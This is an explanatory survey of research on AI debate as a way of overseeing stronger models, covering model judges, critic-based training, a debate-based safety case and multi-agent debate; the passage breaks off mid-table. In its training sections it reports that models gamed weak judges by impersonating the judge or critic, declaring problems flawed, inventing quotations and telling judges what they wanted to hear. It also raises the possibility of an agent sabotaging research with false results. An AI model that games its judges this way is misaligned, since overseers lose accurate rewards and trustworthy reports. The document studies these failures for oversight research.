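Rahman and colleagues' human judges spent about 11 minutes on each debate. At that pace, 100,000 debates would take more than 18,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. Human verdicts also arrive late because developers usually collect them in batches. By the time a batch is ready, the model in training may argue differently than it did in the debates people read. A model can judge each debate as soon as it ends, and it makes large experiments practical. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 model verdicts.

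Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. Most later experiments skip that step and use an existing model that is weaker than the debaters. The weak model stands in for a human judge, and the debaters for future systems more capable than people. This setup assumes that a weak model misjudges arguments much as a person does, and that the gap between two current models resembles the gap between people and those future systems.

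### The comparison with direct answering in 2024

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test with model judges, using nine sets of questions and about five million model calls. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but direct answering was harder to beat.

When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better after a debate than alone. But all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

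Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to benefit from the debates and that Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing because the debaters were no more capable than it was. The two judges of intermediate strength are therefore the best guide to scalable oversight, and debate helped them little or not at all. Some training in judging might have helped, since developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge debates.

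In another version, the stronger model chose which answer to defend, and picked the right one for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Weak judges tended to believe a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher. A developer might still prefer to have an opponent in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

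### Five pairs of models on code and logic

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe 2026 experiments in which debate did better with no information hidden. They used proposer-critic debate between two copies of a strong model. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

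The problems came from programming contests, where tests show whether a program works, and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. To solve one, a model must work out the rule that turns one grid into another, then produce the exact result for a new grid.

The main measure was macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For solutions that are really correct, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two:

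F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

The table shows the results for the five pairs. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a sample of transcripts.

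| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
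| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The other two changes are not, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points. In the three pairs that gained, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from a poor baseline. The original instructions urged the judge to be sceptical, which led it to reject many correct programs. When the researchers removed those instructions, the judge working without a critic did better, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. They did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles.

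*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the full paper on these experiments, also includes an answer-only condition, in which the judge saw only the problem and the solution. Adding a single statement from the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points in the same three pairs. With the simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was about 10 points. Adding a second adviser that defended its own solution did not produce a similar gain, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

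### When a criticism helps

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone cannot explain why only three pairs gained. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that only the successful pairs met.

The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was about as good at this as a judge that saw only the solution, so its criticism added little. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions for itself much less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

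One programming problem asked for a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number, s. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic explained the correct limit and showed that, with three points, the program would treat a total of 3 as possible when the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

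In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

The study has only five pairs, and the two unsuccessful ones failed both conditions, so its results don't show which condition matters more. The pairs that gained were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task.

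In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict as the label. The judge is there because the critic may be untrustworthy, but these critics weren't trained to win and seldom invented flaws. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from an honest critic's greater ability, but not that it can resist a critic trying to mislead it.

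The judge also did not need a full debate. In the pairs that gained, the judge's verdict after the critic's opening statement matched its verdict after the later rounds 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. On these tasks, the critic could often point to a checkable error immediately, which left little for later rounds to resolve. Neither experiment tested models trained to debate, which might make better use of the extra rounds.

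The method also depends on flawed reasoning being a sign of a wrong answer. In pilot debates about mathematics, the models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then point out a real error in the reasoning and push the judge towards rejecting a correct answer.

### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the debates from their human study to eight model judges, which also answered each question beforehand. The table shows six of the judges.

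| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and barely (p = .044). The three small open models all got worse, though only Gemma's decline was significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy after hearing a single consultant as after a debate.

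The training data for most of these models probably included the relevant facts, which left debate little to add. The researchers wanted some judges to start out wrong, as many of the people had, so they instructed half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one. This lowered average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to the other three commercial models. When GPT-5.2 was given a false belief, its accuracy even fell after debate, from 16.7% to 5.6%, whereas people with false beliefs had improved.

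Results from a judge with an assigned belief are hard to interpret. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate.

Rahman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of one human judge at a time. After debates about COVID-19 claims, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

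The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Rahman and colleagues compare the final scores of models and people, while Carro and colleagues focus on how much a debate changes a judge's score. Carro and colleagues' models also beat people on final scores. Without an assigned belief, the five commercial models finished between 79% and 96%, compared with 57.6% for people, and they improved less because they started higher. A persona judge's 78.5% does not show how much the debate contributed, since GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller judge without a persona, only sometimes did better after a debate than when it answered alone.

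The assigned beliefs also differed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the false general belief directly implied the wrong answer, whereas in Rahman and colleagues' study, general views about COVID-19 often had little bearing on a specific claim. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had more evidence to offer because they could cite sources.

Giving GPT-4o a persona made it more accurate, but it did not make it a good substitute for the person it imitated. After debates, persona judges gave the same verdict as the people they imitated 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona did so 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time on true-or-false claims would agree in about 61% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. A developer therefore cannot find out which false arguments would persuade people by testing them on such a model.

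### Letting the debaters agree

In a standard debate, a weak judge must choose between two arguments it may not understand. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that the stronger models first try to settle their disagreement. Each model gives an answer and explains its reasons, and together they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge decides once the models agree or have taken five turns.

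The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions for which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The two small judge models did better than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases with no replies | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
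| Always accepting the better adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did worse than two separate cases, so the replies seem to have made the judges' task harder. But disagreement resolution did slightly worse than a developer would have done without any discussion, by accepting the answer of the adviser known from earlier questions to be usually more accurate.

The judge also had almost no influence on the result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both advisers settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution lost its advantage, and debate scored about three points higher.

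The method assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth. The researchers argue that dishonest models would undermine debate just as much. But debate gives an honest model a reason to keep objecting, while in this method a persuasive dishonest model can win over the honest one before the judge decides. The method may suit systems that developers already have good reason to trust, but debate was meant to handle systems that might be dishonest.

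### Checking a few facts

A small test in 2026 found that giving a judge a way to check facts could make verdicts worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, using descriptions that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a given statement.

When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could ask no questions, 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It won none with twenty questions, though that test covered only 39 debates. A much smaller judge, with eight billion parameters, made more mistakes throughout, and the dishonest debater's win rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

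Some errors came from asking about too much at once. For instance, the judge asked whether one state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed. The fact-checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look wrong. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its case. The smaller judge was especially prone to this.

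A better fact-checker would prevent some errors of the first kind. The second kind is harder to fix, because a debater could learn to include true statements that are easy to check but prove nothing. Verified quotations worked well in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the debaters chose the evidence, but here the judge had to decide what was worth checking.

### Debaters who argue against their own view

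A debater assigned a false answer may believe it, though researchers usually treat its arguments as lies. It may also be bad at arguing for something it doesn't believe. Kenton and colleagues point out that their debaters' training had encouraged honesty, which could have handicapped the dishonest side.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

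Debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This may be because lying is harder than telling the truth, or because the judge shared many of the debaters' views and favoured those positions whoever defended them. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was finding the truth.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater and rated those that went against the debater's belief more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could therefore favour the side the debater rejects. When the models could choose a side, they also tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge, even when this went against their own belief. Choosing an answer this way would mean telling the judge what it wants to hear, which debate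 is supposed to discourage.

### How large a gap debate can bridge

If debate needs a judge that is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them, it should help most when the gap in ability is moderate. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that their results follow this pattern, as Kenton and colleagues' did. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy, and one improved with debate while the other got worse. A model's general strength is evidently a poor guide to whether it will benefit.

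*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a more controlled test by keeping the larger Qwen pair's transcripts and replacing only the judge, with a model as large as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 without a critic but stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84 with one. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors alone. The smaller judge with a critic still did slightly better than the larger judge without one.

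That test made the gap smaller, but scalable oversight has to work as the gap grows. According to the same paper, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 with four games, including debate, the deception game Mafia and a contest over hidden flaws in code. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are based on wins and losses, as in chess. They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but in every game success became less likely as the supervised model grew stronger.

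## Training models by debate

In most of the experiments with model judges, researchers took finished models and told them to argue. Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train models, which is a harder test of the judge. During training, the same judge scores a model's arguments thousands of times, and the model can learn to make whatever arguments that judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake.

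### The training loop

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used a proposer-critic debate in which one model played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model receives Alice's instructions and writes a solution.
2. The same model receives Bob's instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.
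4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded responses more likely.
5. The updated model plays both roles in the next debates.

The system compares responses by picking one turn of a debate at random and generating several versions of it. Suppose Bob writes three critiques of the same solution, which score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The update makes critiques like the third more likely and critiques like the first less likely. Alice learns in the same way, so each side faces a stronger opponent as training continues.

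When people use debate only to answer a question, the model's weights stay the same, and every new question needs its own debate and verdict. Debate training changes the weights, so Kenton and colleagues need only Alice's first answer once the model is in use. They therefore don't mind if Bob sometimes lies, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers, and they compare him to a lawyer who has to argue one side regardless of the facts. They also want to start debate training while the models are still trustworthy enough not to collude against the judge, since two models that already had a reason to deceive the judge might not expose each other.

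### The first attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023) described early work on training debaters to argue about hidden stories in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wrote that this training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and they reported the first clear gain.

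They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same kind of question, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The untrained judge agreed with a single consultant 72% of the time, so they first trained the judge on human verdicts from experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. The debaters then argued against copies of themselves, and each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate.

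Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. Double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, was nearly as accurate as debate, but its accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

This experiment shows that a judge can learn more from trained debaters than from untrained ones, but it can't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own, because the researchers assigned each debater a side. Kenton and colleagues could test that because Alice chose her own answer in their experiment.

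### From 72.6% to 74.7%

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and held back half the problems for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and solved 66.7% of the held-back problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it, so the judge became the less capable of the two, although no information was hidden from it.

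They compared three ways of rewarding Alice. In the first, the judge saw only her solution. In the second, it also saw Bob's critique. In the third, a program compared her answer with the correct one, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% |
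| True answers | 77.30% |

Using the true answers gave a score of 77.30, which was 4.67 points higher than the 72.63 from using the judge without a critic. Adding the critic raised the score by 2.11 points to 74.74, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain is about 21 more correct answers per thousand problems, which is smaller than that percentage makes it sound. The percentage is also uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate is 73.69%, which would reduce the recovered share to 23% if the other two figures stayed the same. The upper limit comes from a single training run, compared with three runs without a critic and four with a critic. Kenton and colleagues also note that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

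### Why the judge's accuracy matters more than the peak

The researchers found each peak in accuracy by checking the model against the true answers throughout training. Debate would be useful to a developer who has no answer key, but that developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked. When the model was trained without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward, the only score such a developer could watch, kept rising.

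With a critic, accuracy climbed more slowly but then stayed close to its peak. The climb was slower partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and because only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts bear no relation to the truth. With TP and FP for the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers it rejects,

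MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

An invented example shows why the researchers preferred MCC to plain accuracy. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. At first the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so it is right 85% of the time, with an MCC of 0.63. After Alice learns to persuade the judge, it accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. It is still right 72% of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.20 because it now accepts nearly everything. Alice's reward rises from 75% to 96%, though she solves no more problems than before.

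In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob, and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not become common, though Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

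Models may also learn to persuade the judge more easily than they learn mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded using the true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while a model rewarded by the judge showed a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many different problems, so a trick that works on one also works on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach a model a habit that it applies to every problem.

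### Why critiques had to stay under 150 words

The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, since a judge that rejects right and wrong answers alike gives Alice little reason to prefer the right ones.

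The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded the limit. He could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. The researchers did not report results for limits above 150 words, so the limit at which training breaks down is unknown.

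Short critiques did not make Bob honest. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding a correct solution earned him nothing. He ended up behaving the same way as when he was instructed to argue against Alice whatever he thought. He often pointed to steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and insisted in capital letters that there were catastrophic errors.

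The 150-word limit on critiques prevents critics from fully explaining some errors. Kenton and colleagues want future debates to allow longer critiques without letting the critic take over, but they expect that models trained by debate will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

A separate test suggests that the judge is one of the limits on training. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob could identify a wrong answer and still struggle to convince the judge, which may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

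### Weaker judges and debaters told to lie

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. The weaker judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as under the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, a single critique had already kept the verdicts stable, and the reply had brought no advantage.

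The debates were unpleasant to read. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it was given both sides' arguments.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in a solution meant to mislead the judge. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened with or without a critic, so debate helped only by keeping the judge reliable afterwards. The test was also mild, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than misleading the judge. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

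Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. Asking Alice for short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. A critic that did not learn along with Alice worked no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two must train together.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. The researchers generated up to 20 versions of each response and kept the one that did best with the judge, which imitates the early effects of training with less compute and without updating any weights. When there was no critic, selecting solutions this way made them more persuasive but less accurate on ten programming problems. Adding a critic reversed the effect, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further.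 Also selecting the best critiques brought no significant gain. Ten problems are too few to settle the matter, and selection can only pick from responses the model already produces, while training can teach it new ones.

### Better answers from a judge that had stopped listening

In another training experiment in 2026, a model's answers improved even though its critic had learned to make the judge reject correct ones. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were the harder ones from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. As the researchers had expected, training with debate raised the model's accuracy on new problems more than training with a lone adviser, but less than training with true answers.

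In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke both second and last, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn, so that the proposer had little to answer, and then attack it in the last turn. A second judge, as capable as the debaters were at the start, also became less accurate, but more slowly.

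The proposer could still improve because the training algorithm compared several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects nearly everything but rejects wrong solutions slightly more often than correct ones, correct solutions still get a higher reward on average, so training reinforces them.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems at the start of training | Much room for improvement | Largely within the model's ability |
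| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, over 500 words |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed accurate much longer than without a critic | Became less accurate |
| Accuracy of answers | Rose, then held | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen model had so little left to learn about these problems that the researchers who used it had to handicap it by cutting its private reasoning short. Kenton and colleagues consider their own conditions more realistic because their model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

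The difference in critique length may matter as much. Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic take over when they set no limit on length, but Alice's accuracy collapsed in their experiment and kept rising in the Qwen runs. The Qwen runs may have been too short for a collapse, or their judge may have kept just enough preference for correct answers to prevent one. The researchers showed results from a single random seed (one random starting point for each method), so the differences between methods could partly be luck.

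Both critics had the same incentive to object to everything, and in the main debates both had the last word. The Qwen researchers suggest having the two sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They had not tested either remedy, and each may lead a trained critic to a subtler trick.

### What makes a judge easier to exploit

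Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the gap itself is the cause, developers will need ever stronger judges as their models improve. In October 2026, Wang asked in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* whether the cause was the gap or the judge's own ability. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) on primary-school word problems, using verdicts from eight judges and no critic.

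Wang measured what share of the wrong answers a judge would have rejected at the start of training it later came to accept. The table gives this share late in training for the smaller model with five of the judges, and the change in the model's accuracy on new problems.

| Judge | Newly accepted share of wrong answers | Model's accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 33% to 9% |
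| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 33% to 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 33% to 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 33% to 30% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers later (a rank correlation of −0.69). A developer could measure that ability before training, on problems with known answers.

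It is less clear what determines how fast the hacking happens. If the gap between judge and model determined it, hacking should take longer when the judge has a larger lead. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet the 0.5B model got half of the previously rejected kind of wrong answer past its judge in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 1.5B model. Another pair of pairings showed the same pattern, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

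Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model it judged. The results therefore do not refute Kenton and colleagues, who were writing about judges less capable than the models they judge.

The errors looked ordinary. One solution that the 7B judge accepted worked correctly through a problem about how many pictures three children drew, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. It contained no impersonation or pressure, and a critic could have refuted it in a few words. The experiment had no critic, so it leaves open whether one would have slowed the decline or found its own way to mislead the same judges.

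### Four claims for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument that the agent will not sabotage the research depends on four claims.

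The first claim is that the agent has become good at the debate game. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that never tries an honest line of argument will not learn that this argument wins. This claim therefore depends on what the researchers call exploration guarantees, or assurance that the model has tried the strategies that matter during training, even if it has a reason to avoid them.

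Kenton and colleagues checked whether Alice and Bob had stopped improving by matching Alice from one point in training against Bob from slightly earlier or later. After about 40% of the training steps, neither player consistently beat older versions of the other. This suggests that they had stopped improving, but not that they were playing well. The separate test with true answers showed that Bob could learn to recognise errors better than his debates indicated.

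The second claim is that an agent that plays the debate game well is honest in most of its answers. This depends on the game's rules. It requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, and good human input, because predictable errors in people's judgements could teach even a perfect player to mislead them.

The third claim is that the agent will not become much less honest once deployed. Its tasks may differ from those in training, so the company continues to train it through debates on its real work. Accuracy stayed stable for a long stretch of Kenton and colleagues' runs, which is encouraging, though the problems used in those runs all came from the same source. Training the agent this way also requires a continuing supply of reliable verdicts.

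The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate some errors. Debate offers honesty on most questions, but not all. Occasional false answers may be acceptable if each answer is one of many experiments and colleagues would notice when results failed to replicate, but not if a single false answer could lead to a disaster. The sketch therefore covers only low-stakes uses, where harm comes only from many errors adding up.

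The remaining gaps in the case are research problems, and people disagree about whether anyone can solve such problems in time. Geoffrey Irving discussed alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions as well as technical methods, so a better debate protocol would not be enough to answer it.

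### Human verdicts in training

None of these training runs used live human verdicts. The rewards came from models or, for comparison, from an answer key. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to the 2018 plan for a model judge trained on human verdicts, but they used verdicts from earlier experiments. No person judged the trained debaters' new arguments or corrected the judge where it had begun to fail.

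Kenton and colleagues do not expect people to return to judging. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in time to supply a reward. They would instead have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Such an audit could have caught the impersonation in their runs without a critic's help, since anyone who read a few solutions would have seen it. A wrong sum in an otherwise correct solution is easier to miss, and the safety case would still need evidence that people get the hardest questions right. Irving has said he hopes for more debate experiments with human participants.

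## Debate among several models without a judge

A judged debate depends on a judge who can tell good arguments from bad ones. In multi-agent debate, the models settle the answer among themselves without a judge. Researchers mostly use it to improve models' answers, and rarely to supervise the models.

### From separate answers to a vote

Most later studies follow the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

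1. Several models, often copies of one model, answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and explanations, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Another set up the wrong equation and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy changed its answer to 560, which was wrong because it still subtracted 35 from the emeralds. In the next round it accepted 595.

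Du and colleagues mainly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a vote without discussion 69%, and the group after discussion 82%. On 100 primary-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The standard errors were about four points, so the difference between voting and discussion on the word problems could be due to chance. Sometimes every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not do. But groups also settled on wrong answers, and the models then confidently affirmed them.

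### Nobody gains by objecting

In judged debate, a debater wins by exposing the other side's error, but multi-agent debate has no winner, so a model that spots a flaw has nothing to gain by insisting on it. The instructions also present the other models' answers as advice, and the models have nothing left to discuss once they all agree. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather agreeable, perhaps because of training on human feedback. Instructions that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

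Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tried to give models an incentive to be correct by telling them that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The models abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the instructions, so training that actually rewarded models for keeping correct answers might work better.

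### How much of the gain comes from voting

A group of models can do better than one model simply because it produces several answers to vote on. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated this effect from the effect of discussion. They had five copies of a small model answer seven sets of questions, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

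| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
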